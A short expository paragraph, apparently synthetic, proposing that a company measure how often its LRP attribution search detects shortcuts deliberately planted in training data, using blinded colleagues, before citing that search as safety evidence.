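A company that wants to cite an LRP search as safety evidence could first measure the search's detection rate. One engineer would plant shortcuts in copies of the training data and train a network on each copy. Colleagues who didn't know what the shortcuts were, or which networks had them, would then search for them with the company's usual propagation rule and software. The test would cover only the kinds of shortcut the engineer thought to plant, but it would show reviewers how many of those the search missed.
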